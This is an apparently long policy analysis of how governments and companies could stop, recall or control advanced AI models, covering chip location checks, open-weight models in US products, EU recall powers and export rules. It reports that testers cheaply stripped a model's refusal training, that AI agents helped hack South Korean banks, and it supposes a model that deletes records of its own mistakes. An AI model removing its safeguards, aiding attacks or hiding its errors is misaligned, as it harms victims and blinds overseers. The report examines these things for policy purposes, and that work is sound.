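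If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. The check fails if the smuggler extracts the chip's secret key. A slow reply also does not prove that the chip has moved, because the network may be congested.

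The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed on 3 December to add three export-control bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

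Nvidia has objected most strongly to remote disabling. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have any. He argued that a switch built into the hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He also argued that a phone's remote-wipe feature is different because the owner controls it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could turn off.

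Reber's argument is much weaker against location checks, because a chip can respond to a timing test without accepting any command to stop. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that Nvidia could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that timing checks protect customers' privacy and would let the US approve more exports with less fear of smuggling.

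However, someone trying to stop K3 would need to know which chips are running it, and a location check shows only where a chip is. The House and Senate versions also cover only chips going to or moving within foreign countries, so a chip that stays in Virginia would need no check. Older chips are another gap, since Hyperstack ran K3 on H100s, which Nvidia had designed years before.

A later stage of the bill could matter more. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version gives the Commerce Department a year to study further measures, including tamper prevention and ways to verify what work a chip is doing. The department could then require any of them within two years. Even if the bill became law this month, any requirement to verify a chip's work might not take effect until late 2029.

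*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) discusses a more drastic proposal, which would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. The licences resemble the expiring keys that a vendor can use for closed models, but they apply to the hardware, so they would also work against open weights. But refusing a licence would stop everything else on the chip along with K3, and whoever controlled the licences could shut down data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A cloud company can stop one customer's model without such licences, so remote disabling is worth considering mainly for clouds that refuse to cooperate.

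### Smaller models, private clusters and foreign clouds

K3's dependence on large machines may not protect anyone for long. Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips catch up with the frontier within a year. This implies that a model as capable as K3 could run at home by the summer of 2027. A ban on K3 in data centres would then do little to stop people from getting the same hacking capabilities.

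It could still work against a fault that only K3 has. If K3's training made it deceive its users, a smaller model that another company trained separately might not share the problem. But a small model trained on K3's answers might pick up the fault along with the skills.

Organisations with enough money can already run K3 on their own servers. Dell's Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a Dell server with B300 chips as compatible. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a bank, a university or a large criminal group could afford. Dell would probably know who bought each one, so a government could trace many of them, but it would have to visit or write to each owner.

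Hobbyists are also getting closer to running K3 on desktop computers. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page described linking groups of 8 and 16 of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktops, each with 128 GB of memory. Sixteen of them have 2,048 GB in total, enough for K3's weights, and would have cost about $64,000 at their launch price. The user had not yet run K3 on them but planned to.

A patient user can run K3 with much less memory by keeping its weights on disk. K3 needs roughly 52 GB of weights for each fragment of text, and a fast disk can read about 10 GB a second, so the computer would produce a fragment about every five seconds, or a 700-fragment answer in an hour. It could go faster if it kept the most-used weights in memory. This is useless for a company with thousands of customers or for an agent that must react quickly, but it may be good enough for a person with one dangerous question.

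Foreign clouds are the largest gap in an American overseer's control. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's Ascend chips both supported K3 as soon as Moonshot released it, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026). Huawei designs its own AI chips, so US rules on Nvidia's hardware would not affect them. The Chinese government could order both companies to stop the model, and might do so if K3 were attacking Chinese hospitals too. It would have less reason to help if it thought Washington was trying to damage a Chinese competitor.

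Customers can also switch hosts quickly. Copying K3 between data centres over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 21 minutes, and Hyperstack took another 11 minutes to start it. If the hosts that obey an order to stop running a model carry a share C of all its use, and a fraction m of that share moves to other hosts, the order stops C(1 − m) of all use. With C at 80% and m at 50%, the order stops 40% of all use.

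The fraction that moves depends on whether the remaining hosts have spare capacity. A cloud needs spare chips for every additional group of users, whereas a website can distribute another million copies of a file at little cost. Moonshot's own computers reached capacity within days of K3's launch.

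## Chinese open-weight models inside American products

A business that builds a downloaded model into its product can stop running the model there, whether or not the developer agrees. A government can therefore limit the use of open-weight models by ordering such businesses to stop using them. How much an order achieves depends on whether the businesses know which models they run and how long they can manage without them.

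The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China spent seven months studying why American companies adopt Chinese models, and published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026. The report is the work of the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who obtained documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

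### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them all through approved service providers based in the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

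DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) explains that DoorDash counted only models that had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving, so the figure leaves out small experiments. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

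Anysphere went further by training Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, from a base model by Moonshot AI and selling it under its own name. The public learned of its origin only after an independent developer recognised the base model. SpaceX has since bought Anysphere.

Alibaba can't switch off Airbnb's assistant, which uses its Qwen model, because Alibaba supplied the model as a file and has no connection to the machines that run it. Stricter terms for the next Qwen would not change that. Airbnb and the service providers that run the assistant can stop it at any time. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns the Reuters news agency, runs a retrained Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure, so an overseer would have to deal with the company itself.

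Composer 2 is in some ways easier to stop than the open-weight Moonshot model it came from, which no one can recall. Cursor's users reach Composer 2 over a network and do not hold its weights, so Anysphere could presumably withdraw it from all of them at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A government order to do so would affect every Composer 2 user but none of the other copies of Moonshot's weights.

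### The comparison with Huawei and ZTE

The chairmen warn that an AI model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin. Composer 2 is their clearest example. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, puts the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at over 100,000. The committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

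They compare this with the spread of telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

The comparison with mobile network equipment is more accurate about how the models spread than about how hard they would be to remove. To replace a radio on a phone mast, a carrier has to buy another one and send a crew to install it. DoorDash said it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately. It estimated up to six months for only one model, which it had embedded in a larger system.

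The models are probably harder to find than the radios, though. A carrier knows which masts it owns and can inspect them, but a company may have bought a product without being told that it runs a Chinese model. Spending records don't help much because the weights are free.

### Recording which models are in use

Two of the committees' twelve recommendations address this, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). One is a standard for recording where models come from. The other is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Software companies already keep similar lists of the components in their programs. The need for these lists became clear in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that keeps logs. Many companies spent weeks searching for Log4j because they did not know which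 of their products contained it.

A useful entry for Composer 2 would list the exact Moonshot model and version, the further training Anysphere gave it, the hash of the resulting file, and the companies that run it. If someone found a fault in the Moonshot model, Anysphere could look up which products it affected. A customer that built its own tool on Composer 2 would copy the entry into its own list, so it would also learn of the fault.

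The list works only if every maker in the chain records the parent model. If each does so with probability q, independently of the others, an overseer can trace a derivative back through k steps with probability q^k. At q = 30%, which is higher than the actual rate on Hugging Face, the overseer could trace 9% of derivatives made in two steps and under 3% of those made in three. If a legal duty raised q to 90%, the figures would be 81% and 73%.

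Even a good inventory will miss things. If every company used DoorDash's $5,000 threshold, an engineer's experiment on one machine would not appear, even if it had access to customers' data. A maker who wants to hide a model's origin can lie about it. An auditor could catch some of these lies by comparing the product's behaviour or weights with those of known models, but that takes skill and time.

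The Trump administration has considered a simpler measure. AsiaOne reports that the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped the publicity would discourage companies from using the models, without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear in November whether the idea had much support. Such a notice would inform customers, but it could omit the model's version and location, which an engineer needs when looking for a faulty model.

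### What it takes to replace a model

Once a business has found the model, it has to replace it. This can be as simple as changing a line in a settings file if the product sends its requests through a common interface and uses the model as published. It is slower if the business has retrained the model. Airbnb would still have its support records, but it would have to train another model on them. If it had made a LoRA file for Qwen, the file would be useless with a different base model. Engineers also tend to adjust their instructions until one model follows them well, and another model may respond to the same instructions differently.

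The business then has to check that the new model works well enough. If testers find no serious error in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, they can be about 95% confident that the model makes fewer than one such error per 1,000 cases, because a model with that error rate would have only about a 5% chance of making none in 3,000 (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). At one error per 1,000, Airbnb's summariser would still produce 250 bad summaries a day. It processes 3,000 cases in about 17 minutes, but a person who needs two minutes to check each summary would take 100 hours.

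Meanwhile, the business either keeps running the faulty model or goes without it. Airbnb could probably do without its summaries for a while, because its staff can read the original cases. Losing the assistant would cause problems sooner. If a support worker can handle 60 exchanges a day (an invented figure), Airbnb would need more than 1,300 workers to replace the assistant.

If a government orders businesses to stop using a model, any business that needs longer than the deadline to replace it goes without for the extra days. DoorDash's hardest replacement would take about 180 days, so a 30-day deadline would leave it without that system for about 150 days. Each day added to the deadline shortens the outage by a day but keeps the faulty model in use for a day longer.

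A business can reduce this problem by testing a spare model in advance, preferably one from an unrelated family, which is unlikely to share the fault. It could then switch within hours. It would have to pay for the extra testing and repeat it whenever either model changed. Few companies will do this for a chatbot, but a hospital or a power company might reasonably do it for a system that matters more. But if one order forces thousands of businesses to switch on the same day, many may choose the same replacement, and its hosts may not have enough chips for all of them.

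### Orders to DeepSeek and Rite Aid

Two earlier orders illustrate how much an order's effect depends on whom it addresses. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. By then the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

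The Garante's order did not cover the weights of R1, the model that had made the app famous. Italians could still download R1 from Hugging Face, and Microsoft had started offering it through its own cloud the day before the order. The order could still succeed by the Garante's own standards, since someone who runs R1 at home sends no data to China. But if the problem had been a dangerous fault in R1 itself, an order to DeepSeek about its app would have left the fault in every downloaded copy.

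In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of AI facial recognition. Rite Aid had installed the technology in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The system wrongly flagged many customers, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. In a settlement, Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the photos and videos it had collected for the system, along with any models or algorithms derived from them.

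The FTC required Rite Aid to identify the outside companies that had received this material, tell them to delete it, and ask them for written confirmation. However, the order bound only Rite Aid. If one of those companies refused, the FTC would have needed a separate case to force it to delete the material.

These terms would suit a company that has sold or lent a derivative to a few dozen known customers. They would be much less effective for a public release, because Alibaba has no complete list of the people who downloaded Qwen and anyone with a copy can pass it on. Rite Aid had to delete its models because the FTC objected to how it had collected and used people's images, so a government that wanted Airbnb to delete a lawfully downloaded copy of Qwen because the model was faulty would need a different legal basis.

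### Would American models be easier to recall?

The committees want to keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow procedure for waivers in the federal cases. They also want the US government to build up American open-weight models as an alternative. China's embassy in Washington said its government opposes politicising trade and technology. In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

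These critics have an obvious interest, but the chairmen partly agree with them about cost. In their July letter, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledge that Chinese models can be cheaper, capable and easier to customise. In the latest independent ranking the committees looked at, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. AsiaOne notes that even a US government website ran a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to help people search proposed federal regulations.

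The committees also concede that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Moolenaar replies that other risks remain wherever the model runs. The best evidence for this is independent researchers' finding that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. Such a fault is in the weights, so it would remain when the model runs in an American data centre, and ordinary tests could easily miss it. This is a good reason to test Chinese models carefully, and arguably to keep them out of power stations until that testing is done.

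Replacing Chinese open-weight models with American ones would only partly address the recall problem. Amazon couldn't switch off a downloaded copy of Ergo, just as Alibaba can't switch off Airbnb's copy of Qwen. Washington could more easily make Amazon than Alibaba explain a fault and publish a repair, which is an advantage, but each business would still have to install the repair. Companies might also prefer a model that no government can take from them overnight, as Washington did with Fable 5.

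### Zhipu's model and the South Korean banks

Orders to businesses do little to stop people who want to use a model for crime. For criminal use, the committees worry most about models from Zhipu, the Chinese company that trades abroad as Z.ai. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier because it considered the model too dangerous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work.

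Its safety training offers little protection. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' estimate that testers spent $4,400 to cut the share of requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American companies need a licence to export controlled goods to it, but the listing does not by itself stop anyone from downloading what Zhipu publishes. The committees conclude that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to trail by a safe six months in cybersecurity. This may go slightly too far, since Epoch AI still put the gap at six to seven months in October, but a gap of that size gives defenders little time.

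The committees cite South Korea as an early warning. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of its largest banks and other financial companies, apparently with the help of AI agents. By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The records included names, contact details and national identity numbers, but regulators had found no sign that the hackers got account or card numbers. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers.

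The security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker seems to have relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, with some use of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. A hosting company could have closed the attacker's account, but could not have stopped a copy on the attacker's own machine. Losing one model probably would not have delayed the attacker for long, since they were already using models from three developers.

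South Korea's privacy regulator had already raised concerns about DeepSeek's handling of personal data, which led the company to suspend new downloads of its app there for about ten weeks from February 2025. Like the Italian order, the suspension dealt with data going to China. It did not protect Korean banks from someone using a later DeepSeek model against them.

After the breaches, police opened a full-scale investigation and identified 28 internet addresses connected to the attacks, most of which the attacker had used to hide their tracks. On 6 October, financial authorities warned consumers and began a month of extra measures against fraud, as Jun (2026) reported in *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*. Inspectors checked 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, commonly missing security updates or a lack of round-the-clock monitoring.

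The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, admitted to parliament that the government's early response had been inadequate. The commission wants to make chief executives and boards more accountable for security. It is also considering loosening the rules that separate banks' internal systems from outside networks, so that banks can use outside AI services to find their own weaknesses. When lawmakers questioned the heads of five major banks on 19 October, the bankers apologised or promised stronger security, according to Lee (2026), in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*.

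None of these measures tried to take DeepSeek's model out of use, which was sensible because regulators can make a bank install its updates but have no way to find every copy of V4.1-Flash. In *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, Smalley (2026) quotes South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, as saying that people without specialised skills can now hack easily with AI. If he is right, others could repeat the attacks with the same files even after one attacker is arrested.

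The American committees' plan to keep Chinese models out of federal work would not have stopped this attacker either. The committees also recommend sharing threat information and strengthening defences, which is closer to what South Korea did and more likely to help a bank.

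## Legal recall powers and rules before release

Italy's order to DeepSeek concerned personal data and did not restrict the R1 weights. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make developers recall general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. This power covers open-weight models, but the Commission can require only the developer to recall them, and by then the developer has little control over the copies.

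### Recall and withdrawal in the EU's AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. The provider is whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, even free of charge.

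The Act's definition of recall is looser than the ordinary one, because a measure counts if it aims to take copies out of use, even if it fails. A developer that asked every known user to delete a model might have recalled it in law even if most of them ignored the request. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist's copy seems to fall outside a recall. Both definitions concern AI systems, such as a finished chatbot. The Act does not define the recall of a model, and a court would probably adapt the definition for systems.

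According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for the most extreme case.

The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. Its *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so every developer with turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million maximum.

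In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission's AI Office calls technical talks with providers a "first tool of choice". If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. For this it needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the AI Act.

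The Act places fewer requirements on most open-weight models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and business customers. This exemption doesn't apply if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such capabilities.

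Kimi K3 is almost certainly above that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each fragment of text. K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would have crossed the threshold after about 16 trillion fragments. Leading developers have trained on more text than that since 2025. K3's licence restricts large hosting companies, so it probably doesn't count as free and open-source anyway.

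### What a recall of K3.1 Pro could achieve

Suppose an AI Office evaluation finds that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro often deletes the records of its own mistakes when working as an agent, and the Commission requests a recall. Moonshot can stop serving the model to Europeans, delete the weights from its Hugging Face page, and publish a warning and a corrected version. It can also ask its contracted hosts to stop serving the model, and its contracts may let it force them to. Many ordinary users would lose the model or switch to the corrected version.

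Moonshot can do little about everyone else, because it does not know who has the file and cannot withdraw permission from those who have kept to its terms. A request to Moonshot would also not cover most derivatives. The Commission may have nobody else to ask about them, because its 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who retrains a model as a new provider only if the retraining used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Hardly any derivatives come close. National authorities can order the recall of a finished AI system that presents a risk, including one built on K3, but they have to find the businesses one at a time.

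Moonshot is also in Beijing. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that the Act's rules for open models depend on the developer being subject to European jurisdiction, which the Act cannot guarantee. Foreign providers of systemic-risk models must appoint a representative in the EU, but it is hard to collect a fine from a representative with no money. The Next Web notes that the Act will overwhelmingly police companies from outside Europe. The Commission has the most power over developers that could lose European customers, such as Google, or that are based in Europe, such as Mistral. Mistral would have to comply, but it could not recall the copies of Mixtral that it released over BitTorrent.

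The Commission could achieve much more before a developer publishes a model's weights. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and it can demand access to the weights to test them. An interim measure could then keep the weights private temporarily. A developer might object that it has not broken the Act because it has released nothing. A developer might also publish the weights under a licence that excludes Europeans, as Meta did with Llama 4, and argue that it is not supplying the EU market, even though Europeans could still download them.

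### California's shutdown duty

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that matched a developer's duties more closely to its control. The bill would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training, the model and its derivatives. This duty covered only what the developer controlled. Wiener amended the bill to make that clear after open-source developers complained that they could not shut down other people's copies.

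The shutdown duty would therefore have had no effect on weights on other people's machines. SB 1047's release rule was stricter and would have barred a developer from making a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. An open-weight developer would have had to consider what others might do with its model while it could still withhold the weights.

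Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to be able to shut down their models.

### Published weights under American export rules

American export controls generally exclude technology that anyone can freely obtain. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control on the weights of the most capable closed models (classification 4E091) that excluded published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reasoning that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But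 Major Questions Remain* gives the more practical reason that nobody can contain the spread of published weights. In May 2025 the department began to rescind the whole rule, including this control, and told its officials not to enforce it.

Commerce could change its judgement of the benefits and risks as models improve, but the practical difficulty would remain. Khawam would therefore aim export controls at chokepoints. Once a model is public, the obvious chokepoints are the chips and rented computers that run it. The developer is a far better chokepoint while the model is still private.

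The Commerce Department stopped foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 with a single letter. It might send a similar letter to an American company that planned to publish its models' weights, but forbidding publication would raise a constitutional objection that mostly did not apply to the Anthropic order.

### Are weights speech?

If weights count as speech, requiring developers to get a licence before publishing them is a prior restraint, which American courts are more reluctant to uphold than almost any other limit on expression. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that courts have consistently treated computer code as protected speech, and that such a rule would therefore have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test.

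US courts have given mixed rulings on how far free-speech law protects publishing code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that kept him from publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and never reheard it. Another appeals court held in 2000 that code is protected speech. A third agreed in 2001 that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

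Weights resemble the DVD program more than Bernstein's code. Bernstein wanted to explain an idea to other cryptographers, who could read his code. No person writes a model's weights, and people can understand very little by reading them. Developers can reply that they publish weights partly so researchers can study them, and that a language model's output is much closer to speech than an unlocked film is.

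Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment covers model weights, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set such protections for film censorship in 1965, requiring the censor to bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Similar rules would suit weights fairly well. They would let officials delay a release for a few weeks, but not indefinitely stall an application from a company they disliked, which is a real worry after Washington's quarrel with Anthropic. The hard part would be getting a judge to weigh secret technical evidence about a new model in that time.

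Chinese developers cannot claim First Amendment rights for what they publish in China, but Americans can claim a right to receive it. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban on downloading Chinese weights could face the same objection.

The US government has not set up a licensing system so far. Its voluntary review of AI risks excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association after some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models. For now, American developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe to publish.

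### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a policy that set conditions for publishing its weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek would assess its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company must test the weights without the hosted service's safeguards, as downloaders would run them.

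| Tier | Ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek needs before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A routine safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against the company's "red lines", steps to reduce the risk, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

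DeepSeek would grade a model in each area separately, so it could be L1 for biology and L3 for hacking. The L3 grade alone would keep the weights private unless DeepSeek could document the margin. DeepSeek might still approve the model for its own servers, where it could withdraw the model later.

The rule for L1 is partly reasonable, because a hacking model adds little danger if people can already download a slightly better one. But the tiers compare only ability, so they don't account for a weaker model that has faults of its own, such as a tendency to deceive its users. The thresholds also rise whenever anyone publishes a stronger model. If Moonshot releases a dangerous model, the next DeepSeek model that falls just short of it becomes L1.

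DeepSeek also approves its own L2 and L3 releases, through a committee of at least seven members drawn from its management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts but does not have to.

*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reported on 4 December that the policy document had gone from DeepSeek's website, and based its account on copies that users had saved. It is unclear why DeepSeek removed the document or whether the policy is in force. DeepSeek may be revising it, or may have had second thoughts after developers took it as a sign that the company would stop publishing weights, although the document said plainly that DeepSeek remained committed to publishing them.

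Other developers could copy DeepSeek's policy of approving hosting and publication separately, even if DeepSeek drops it. A developer can host a model first, watch what goes wrong, and publish the weights later. Suppose, for illustration, that customers have a 50% chance of exposing a given serious fault in any three months. Waiting three months before publishing would then catch half of such faults, and waiting six months would catch three-quarters. Waiting would still miss faults that appear only after someone retrains the model.

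Waiting has a commercial cost, though. Another six months would have put K3.1 Pro about eight months behind the best closed models at release instead of two, and by then many customers would have wanted something newer.

### China's export proposal

The Chinese government may decide some of these releases itself. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. The proposal would exempt technology already in the public domain through open-source release or an academic paper.

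Until the revised list takes effect, exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or let a foreigner take control of its owner. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. These requirements suit a sale to a known customer much better than a public download, because the developer cannot name the recipients of a public download.

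谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Chinese ministries want to ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. A developer that open-sources a restricted AI technology would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it reports the release. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export, though lower-risk cases, such as installing it on the developer's own overseas cloud, would get an automatic licence. Letting foreigners use the model over a network would not count as an export.

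*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) reports further details from a state-linked account on the messaging service WeChat. The entry for large models covers those that took more than 10^26 operations to train, have more than 2 trillion weights, or rank among the ten most capable in the world. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but it was public before the announcement, so the exclusion should apply. A new model of that size would need a licence. According to the account, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to open-source their models and license them overseas.

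In June the United States treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export but did not restrict published weights. China would do nearly the opposite, controlling the transfer of weights but not hosted use. China's approach makes more sense for an overseer that wants to be able to stop a model later, because the developer keeps control of a hosted model. But the automatic licence would remove much of that advantage. A developer might have to wait for an ordinary licence to install a restricted model at one foreign bank, but would get permission almost at once to offer the same model to the whole world.

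Officials could make the licence less automatic in future. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing can already stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means, so it must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and perhaps cloud customers, and they undercut expensive American rivals. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's position, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change it, and officials could then use the export list to refuse licences.

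### The case for publishing anyway

Dries Buytaert, who founded the Drupal web-publishing software, accepts that release is irreversible but still wants governments to allow it by default. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Catastrophic harm here means mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud. Otherwise, Buytaert argues, the law should hold developers responsible for training and testing, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product makers for what a model may do inside their products, and users for deliberate misuse.

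This approach suits ordinary products well. A company that lets an AI agent delete customer records without approval has made a mistake that the model's developer could not prevent. The approach also keeps the largest laboratories from using safety rules to shut out competitors, a fair concern since some of them supported rules on open models. But it works badly against someone who intends harm and removes every restriction, and it would not have stopped the attacks on South Korea's banks.

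Any one country would find it hard to meet the requirement that a ban reduce the danger. If the United States had blocked a model like K3, Moonshot would have released it from China. That is a good reason not to block a model that rivals are about to match. It is a weaker reason when a model is well ahead of every open rival, because even a few months' delay would give banks and hospitals time to fix their software. By July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model was dangerous enough to block, but expected that one eventually would be. Unless a government tests a model before release, it may get clear evidence of the danger only afterward.

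Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because it would otherwise leave the field to China. Businesses that now choose Qwen for its price and quality might well choose a safer model that matched it on both, but criminals would keep using whichever model worked best.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

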